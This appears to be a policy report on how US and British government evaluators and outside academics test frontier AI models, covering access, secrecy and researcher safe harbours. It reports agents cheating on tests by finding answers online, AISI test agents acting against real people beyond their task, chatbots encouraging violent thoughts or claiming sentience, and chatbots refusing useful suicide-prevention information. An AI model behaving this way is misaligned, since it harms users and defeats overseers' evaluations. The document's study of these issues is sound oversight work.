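The security case is strongest against handing out copies of the weights, because even two holders are a risk and the developer cannot undo a leak. It is also strong against letting many people use an unreleased model with its safeguards off, particularly if the model is good at hacking. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a released one, because a rival state that waits for the public release is always some months behind. Access to secret test questions and records of unfixed weaknesses should also be limited to very few people.

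Fine-tuning, raw reasoning records and log-probabilities pose an intermediate security risk. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and detailed outputs make it easier to train a copy. But a developer can offer all three on its own servers, log what testers do and end their access on a fixed date. The number of testers it can safely admit depends on how well it monitors them. If it has already given the same access to thousands of company employees, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a dozen academics would add little risk.

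Security is a weak reason to restrict research on a released product, and no reason to restrict research on models whose weights are already public. Researchers studying a released product may need to send more queries than customers are allowed, which carries some risk because mass querying is one way to copy a model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way. But developers already have to watch for suspicious querying by customers, and they can monitor known researchers in the same way.

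## How do the American and British government evaluators work?

The United States and Britain already have vetted bodies that test frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily in both countries. In the United States, CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, tests models for several kinds of danger. Since the summer of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, has helped lead a separate process for models that are good at hacking. In Britain, AISI tests models with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

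### The American centre and its agreements

The American centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Both companies agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for a public account of the tests.

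The agreements of 5 May 2026 brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. A spokesperson described the 2024 partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

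Under these agreements, the centre can test a model before launch, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer. It uses the agreements for safety and also to inform the government about the state of international AI competition. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased advanced models. These evaluations may cover fewer than 40 models, since the centre can evaluate the same model more than once.

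Evaluators from other agencies can join the centre's tests, including those run in classified settings or with the model's safeguards off. They also give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts it convenes. The centre is small and needs this help because knowledge of particular weapons is spread across the government. For example, the nuclear specialists who tested Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 worked for the Department of Energy.

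Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had designated the centre as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. But less than a month after the May agreements, the president gave other departments the job of measuring how well models can hack.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a new testing process: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's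 *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

The three departments first develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. They also need a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

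A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer. If officials have to test the model to decide, they may have access to it for some time before the next step begins.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that receive the model early, for instance to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The public release may come later.

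The Information reported that an earlier draft of the order had proposed up to 90 days. A developer that grants the full 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, will just meet the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues suggest for their first two levels of access. They suggest more time for a step-change in capability, which is when a government would most want to look closely.

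The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Previously, developers made this choice themselves, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes the change as a requirement for explicit government approval of partner lists. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases and said participation is voluntary. The order only calls on the two sides to "collaborate" on the selection.

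The order brings in outside researchers through a clause on the classified tests, which calls for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It does not define "researchers" or "as appropriate", so officials could comply by publishing every result or by showing a summary to one cleared laboratory. The clause covers only assessments, so it gives researchers no right to test the model. A university might get the model as a trusted partner, but the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Researchers whom officials turn away cannot sue under the order, because section 5 rules out any right enforceable in court.

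Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could therefore miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part. It could also miss them if the criteria are too narrow or the review too short.

### What the government kept private

The deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework was 1 August. By 4 August, officials had briefed a handful of companies on the framework and told them that the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Critics in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding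 which companies get a head start.

The threshold is also classified, so the public cannot tell which models have crossed it. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court for it. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

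The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private, and the order gives no reason for classifying the tests. The order does commit the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and it allows nondisclosure rules when a developer hands over a model. The general arguments for keeping a hacking test secret also apply here, since a published test could guide attackers and let developers train for it.

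These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret much better than they justify keeping the framework secret. The order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the rules for taking part. The government could publish how a company applies, how long a review lasts and how officials choose trusted partners without revealing any questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects to the power the order gives the NSA director. It reads the order as having the same official set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no chance for anyone outside the government to catch a mistake. But the order's wording is ambiguous. It has the director make "such a determination" just after a passage about determining the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, to decisions about individual models, or to both.

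The objection holds on any of these readings, because the NSA helps to develop the tests and no outsider checks them. Suppose the classified test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 80, and a software fault makes 25 of the tasks impossible to complete. No model can score more than 75, so none will ever be covered, however dangerous it is. Somebody at CISA might notice the fault when the director consults the agency. An outside expert cannot notice it without seeing the test. (The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the tests.)

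The NSA may also want to use the models it measures, because strong hacking skills that make a model more dangerous in other people's hands also make it more useful to a spy agency. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

The US government can also pressure a developer in other ways. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a Commerce Department directive. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Access returned only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web.

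That same month, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of its next model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". A developer that has seen these events may volunteer for testing because it fears the consequences of refusing.

This pressure could bring in more models for testing than a purely voluntary system would, but it does not give the evaluators a dependable right of access. Officials can apply it to one company and not another, and developers have no published rule setting out what would satisfy them.

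The administration's new AI task force has since said, on 9 October, that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But developers can still decline to submit a model for testing.

### What AISI does, and with what

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI describes its mandate as studying what advanced AI can do and what effects it has, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. It also works with developers, researchers and other governments to influence how companies build AI. It is a research body and cannot order a company to change a model or delay a release.

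CAISI, the American evaluator, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press. That ratio implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has brought leading technical specialists into government even though it pays less than private companies, and that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

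AISI has tested closed models including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also tests models whose weights are public, which it can do without anyone's permission. In one such study, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

That result suggests what AISI would lose if developers stopped cooperating. AISI could still learn a good deal about models' hacking ability by testing open ones, though several months after closed models reached the same level. It could also test the closed models once they went on sale, but with their safeguards on.

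The test on the Zero Energy network, the simulated company that two OpenAI models broke into, shows how AISI's results reach the rest of government. AISI had expected to use the network for months, but the models succeeded the first time it tried them. Their fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish report. The prime minister received the findings before his speech on AI control on 30 November, and AISI published them the next day. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC, in a companion post, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

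AISI published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter protections against hacking. The public therefore learned what the model could do without those protections only after it was on sale. These accounts don't show whether AISI's test changed OpenAI's release plans.

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs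 its tests.

A clearance did nothing to prevent this accident, because nobody leaked or misused a secret. The pause also matters more when few teams have deep access. If one of two such teams stops its riskiest tests for a month, there may be nobody else with the access to run them.

### The American request to test first

During the same period, the White House put AISI's access at risk by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models first. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says that *Politico* revealed the request on 24 September, citing a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

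The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Mint interprets this as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. Bloomberg had previously reported that the company gave no explanation for excluding AISI. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

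Letting one government test first makes some sense. If a model can find flaws in American government networks, officials would want to repair them before anyone else can look for them. But testing in turn delays the second review. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and AISI needs 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Both can finish in 30 days if they work at the same time, but they need 58 if AISI has to wait. A developer unwilling to delay its launch another four weeks will release the model before AISI has finished.

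On 11 October, 17 days after *Politico* revealed the request, the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed it. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is the best evidence that the reversal had a practical effect. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have access. Only legislation could give it the power to compel companies, and a British law might still be hard to enforce against a developer that keeps an unreleased model in the United States.

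### How the two countries compare

| | CAISSI | Process under Executive Order 14409 | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Existing agency funds | About $80 million |
| Risks it tests for | Threats to national security, including hacking and chemical weapons | Hacking | Hacking, biological misuse, persuasion, models acting outside their instructions |
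| What the public sees | No recent test reports | The order, but not the framework or the tests | Selected results and methods |

The budgets in the table understate what the United States spends on testing, because the NSA and other agencies pay for their share from their own funds, and the NSA's budget is secret. It is fairer to compare the two civilian bodies. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including office costs, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

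Most of the cost of testing lies in building new tests. At the median price of $168 a run, AISI's 12 attempts on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000. GPT-6 Astra cost more, at a median of $429 for each success, but that is still little compared with the five months it took to prepare the network. An evaluator with little money can afford to repeat an old test on a new model, but it will struggle to replace the test once models can pass it. Zero Energy lasted only one round.

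The two countries can save some of this effort by sharing tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it could also lead two evaluators to make the same mistake. Matching results from Inspect are therefore weaker evidence than matching results from separately written programs.

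Comparing the two governments' secrecy requires considering what each is describing. In its 1 December report on Zero Energy, AISI disclosed faults in its own test. For example, one of Windows' built-in defences was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. This lets readers judge how far the result applies to a real company.

A day later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. American developers had told them of AI discoveries that affect the security of some systems in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the systems. Outsiders therefore could not check that judgement. However, naming a weak system in real use could help criminals attack it,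 a risk that does not arise with an invented company such as Zero Energy, so AISI might also have kept quiet in the same position.

The CAISSI column may change first. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian control. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would require companies to disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors.

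The American centre examines a wider range of risks than the executive order covers. In October, Scale AI published a test called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first test from that partnership. AISI covers a wider range still, and has published large experiments in *Science* on how well AI models persuade people.

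The order's process has the narrowest scope of the three. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Its developer could still offer it to CAISI, but the NSA would have no reason under the order to examine it.

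## What do academics and civil society find that government testers do not look for?

Government testers mostly look for ways a model could threaten national security. They do much less to find out whether a model treats people unequally, leaks their personal details or worsens a mental illness. Academics, charities and journalists study these harms, often with no more access than a customer has.

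### The gap in scope

When the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it listed what the centre would test in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list also includes foreign influence, but only through the AI systems of America's adversaries. A test of whether an American chatbot nudges American voters towards one party would not fit this list. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) similarly emphasises risks to national or economic security.

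The British government narrowed AISI's remit in February 2025. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AISI does study some effects on ordinary people, as its experiments on persuasion show, so the gap is narrower in Britain than in the United States.

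Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, measured how thoroughly developers and others report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, from 0 (no evaluation of the subject) to 3 (an evaluation described in detail). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Reuel and colleagues also looked at joint evaluation reports from AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but left them out because those reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

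These averages probably exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues counted developers' reports whether or not they mentioned a subject, but found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly all of those papers would contain one. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test is.

Some developers have reasons to avoid these subjects. A representative of one commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate.

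### Chatbots and mental health

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested whether chatbots could do a therapist's job. They drew their standards from ten guidelines and manuals for mental health professionals. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, including delusions and suicidal thoughts. In one message, a person who has just lost their job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A safe reply does not name any, but GPT-4o suggested seeing a mental health professional and then named some.

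GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 16 human therapists. On delusions, GPT-4o's replies were appropriate only about 45 per cent of the time. The team also typed the ten messages into five publicly available therapy bots, which averaged about 50 per cent. Ten messages are too few to rank the bots, because the standard error for a bot that gets half of them right is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 16 percentage points.

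None of this required special access, because the Llama weights are public and the other systems were open to customers. All the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but anyone can send the same ten messages to a new one.

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review for readers in several fields, describes a study in which ChatGPT would not name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Gemini would not directly answer a question about how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities would usually count a refusal as a safeguard working, even when, as in these cases, it keeps useful information from the person asking.

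A later study needed no access to a model. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Many came from a support group. The conversations contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label them using 28 categories.

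The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations also tended to go on much longer after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic exchanges may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to have them.

The team checked 560 of the labels by hand. Agreement with Gemini was 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, not much below the 0.613 among the human labellers themselves. A more serious limit is that the team chose participants because they had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Developers hold all their users' conversations and can estimate how common such conversations are, as OpenAI has done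 for signs of suicidal intent.

CAISI probably would not have found either result, because neither concerns national security. AISI could easily have run the ten-message test if somebody there had thought of it. It would have had more trouble getting the chat logs, since distressed people may not want to give their private conversations to a government security institute. A test before release could also miss a problem that develops over thousands of messages.

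Other parts of government do act on these harms. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". But they have no routine early access to models.

### Agents that look up the answers

Official and outside testers overlap more in their work on AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used the access that developers sell to any programmer to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

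The team used language models to search the records of many of these runs for odd behaviour. In eight cases on one benchmark, an agent found the answers online instead of doing the task. Other agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card. Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

The records also exposed a fault in the test software. One of the agents supplied with an airline customer-service benchmark had been given examples from the test itself, so the team threw out its results. Making a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which is evidence against assuming that a bigger computing budget will always bring out a model's full ability.

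Government testers would probably have found the cheating, because CAISI found similar cheating in its own tests. On a set of 40 hacking tasks, it caught GPT-5 finding solutions on the internet in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one. It had built a tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. AISI has also examined its own records, including 6,390 from one set of tests described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Government testers would be less likely to find the credit card mistake, because a team that tests hacking and weapons knowledge has little reason to ask an agent to book a flight.

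### A ranking that companies could game

Some problems lie outside the model. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They combined public data with records they collected from the site and results from models they entered themselves.

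Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies test privately and publish only the score they liked best. To see how much that could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 10 points, and a gap of 17 between identical copies could easily arise by chance. A single copy's score is right on average, but the highest of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors too high. A company could therefore gain about 20 points without improving its model, by entering 27 identical copies and publishing the best result.

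Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on the site. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. A competitor has a motive to find fault, but it may also be the first to notice rules that favour others.

An official evaluator would almost certainly have missed this, because even complete access to Llama 4's weights would not have shown how many other versions Meta had tried or how the website treated them.

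### Why many weak searches can beat two strong ones

These findings came from people who looked where official testers had little reason to. A simple calculation shows why breadth can matter more than depth. Suppose a model has two flaws, one that an examiner can find only by looking at the model's internals and another that appears only in a specialised subject, such as advice about a rare illness.

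In this example, which uses invented numbers, two deep teams and sixty outside researchers all search independently for two flaws, one internal and one specialised. Each deep team has a 70 per cent chance of finding the internal flaw, while the outside researchers have no chance of finding it. Each team and each researcher has a 5 per cent chance of finding the specialised flaw.

| Who searches | Finds the internal flaw | Finds the specialised flaw | Finds both |
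|---|---|---|---|
| Two deep teams | 1 − 0.3² = 91% | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% | 9% |
| Sixty outside researchers | 0% | 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% | 0% |
| Everyone | 91% | 96% | 87% |

About sixty teams with deep access could match the outside researchers at finding the specialised flaw, but giving that many people deep access would create the security risks described earlier.

The 95 per cent figure depends on the researchers searching in different ways. Suppose they form six groups of ten and everyone in a group runs the same test, so that all ten find the flaw or all ten miss it. That leaves six separate searches, and the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent.

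A shared blind spot has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the flaw appears only in a language that none of the sixty researchers speaks. If it appears in a language they do speak, each has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, so each researcher's overall chance is still 5 per cent. But the group now finds it only about half the time, and adding another sixty people who speak the same languages would hardly help.

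The outside community is less varied than one might expect from its size. Six of the therapy study's seven authors also worked on the study of chat logs, and Kapoor co-wrote both *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Three of the four studies used language models to grade answers or read records, so a weakness common to those models could lead several teams to miss the same thing.

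Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers also study mostly American models, followed by Chinese ones, and suggest that this is mainly because those models are popular. Hardly anyone examines the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned these conditions, and third parties mostly lacked the information to do better. To assess environmental impact, outsiders need to know how much computing a developer used and where, but one person told Reuel and colleagues that some computing companies won't even disclose the zip code of a data centre.

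The example is unfair to outside researchers in one respect, because they can find internal flaws in models with public weights, and some of those flaws may occur in closed models too. For example, academics have studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of task can make it behave badly in response to unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's activations before this training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

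AISI's staff could do this kind of research, since they fine-tuned models in their sandbagging experiment. But a team that fine-tunes a model to bring out its hacking ability might not think to ask it about anything else afterwards, and so could miss the change in the model's wider behaviour.

### Shallow, repeated and late

Defenders of official testing can reply that much outside work is shallow, and that many quick tests will produce false alarms as well as discoveries. If each of the sixty researchers also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that does not exist, the developer can expect three false reports for every model. When the specialised flaw is real, three researchers on average will find it. True and false reports may look much the same to the developer, and someone with better access has to sort them out.

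Outside researchers also repeat one another's work. Several groups independently found that agents look up answers during tests. NIST cites Scale AI, which found that models' scores fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. It also cites users of a coding benchmark, who caught agents searching a project's history for information about later changes to the code. Some of this effort was probably wasted, but the groups used different tests, so their combined results are better evidence that the problem is widespread than any single result.

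The most serious complaint is that outside findings arrive late. Researchers who depend on the public product can't start until people are using it. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and no later analysis could help them. But once outsiders have discovered a problem, others can test for it before release. A developer or an official team could put the ten therapy messages to an unreleased model in a few minutes.

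Governments could also hire people with the missing expertise. A psychiatrist or a discrimination lawyer would cost no more than many security specialists. On an official team, they could examine a model before release with its safeguards off. This would work well for harms that ministers want examined. It would be harder for CAISSI, whose small budget already has to cover weapons and hacking.

However, the reason Britain gave for dropping bias from AISI's work was that the institute should concentrate on security, not money. In the United States, Lutnick complained when he announced CAISI that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. An expert on political bias hired by either body would still need permission to study the subject. Academics need funding too, but they can apply to several foundations and universities, and one minister cannot make all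 of those funders drop a subject.

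## On what terms can outside researchers study these models?

Academics can study subjects that a minister has told an official evaluator to drop, but they need the developer's permission to use a closed model. They usually get it by opening an account like any other customer, paying for their queries and accepting terms of use that often forbid the behaviour they want to investigate.

### Rules, accounts and bills

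In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. For example, a university group testing how easily people can talk a chatbot into writing hate speech would break the usage policy by asking for it, whatever the reason. A developer could close the account of anyone who broke the terms, or sue them.

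"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation, over tests that found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. Midjourney also gave suspended users no refund and blocked them from opening new accounts with the same credit card or email address.

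These reports come from the team and its colleagues, so they can't show how common suspensions were, and the team says OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But the sample also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. Some who went ahead chose milder tests than they wanted, or waited to see what happened to others. A suspension can hurt even a group that has finished its test, because the group may need the same account for all its other work.

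Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and found that thorough testing could be too expensive for some of them, and that most developers did not make clear when they had changed a model or the filters around it. Such unclear changes are a bigger problem for a group with a low usage limit. A group that needs 50,000 answers and can collect 1,000 a day will take 50 days. If the developer replaces the model after 30 days, the last 20,000 answers come from a different system, and the group may not know.

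Few outside researchers see a model before its release. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers who gave outsiders early access mostly did so to study risks the developers already considered important.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and within set rules. By 2024 several companies had made such promises to people looking for ordinary security holes, such as a way into another user's account. Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to extend these promises to research on any behaviour their usage policies forbid.

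American law lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorisation or bypass a technical lock on copyrighted material. Under the legal half of the proposal, the developer would promise not to bring either kind of claim against good-faith researchers, and would waive any terms of use that prevented their research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can't waive criminal law, so someone who generated illegal images as a test could still be prosecuted.

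The technical half deals with account suspensions. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A developer that did not want to share that decision could instead explain each suspension, hear appeals and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who misused a flaw or published it too early would lose it. This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can review months of conduct, but less well for suspensions, because a developer may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about nerve agents. Approving researchers in advance would help with suspensions, but it would bring back some of the vetting that wide access is meant to avoid.

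The promise also gives researchers little protection if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, because a researcher whose findings embarrass the company would have to rely on its goodwill.

### What developers have adopted

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Stanford HAI's policy brief on the 2024 paper, says that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest, having extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. In a July 2024 copy of its bounty terms, OpenAI promises protection for research on "model issues" that follows its policy.

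Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is narrower. In it, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security holes in its websites and applications, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic also keeps the final say on who acted in good faith, and it repeated both points in its bug bounty terms of May 2026. The company does ask people to email it about jailbreaks, but without saying that their accounts will be safe if they had to break the usage policy to find one.

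In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other firms, launched a standard promise that any company can adopt. Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company exempts good-faith AI research from its terms of use and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. HackerOne adds that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and should not withdraw the protection afterwards. The statement does not mention account suspensions, so a company could adopt all of it and still lock a researcher out.

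Neither of the two best-known developers embraced the standard at its launch. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept a tighter grip on their own programmes, and neither company commented. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 terms has nothing entered for the AI safe harbour. (The entry for the older security safe harbour is blank too, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic had turned the new one down.)

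### Reporting a flaw once

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and Anthropic asks researchers to report it separately to each affected company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

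The forms also vary greatly in length. Someone reporting a security flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two American coordinating bodies, CERT and MITRE, would face 102 to 121 fields in total. The team's system, FLARE-AI, replaces these forms with one of up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The researcher chooses the recipients and the system sends the report to all of them. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, as the lead author and others proposed in 2025.

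OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several of the organisations consulted have committed to connecting their systems to it. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The design gives researchers no legal protection, so someone who fears a lawsuit still has much the same reason to stay quiet.

### Programmes that researchers can apply to

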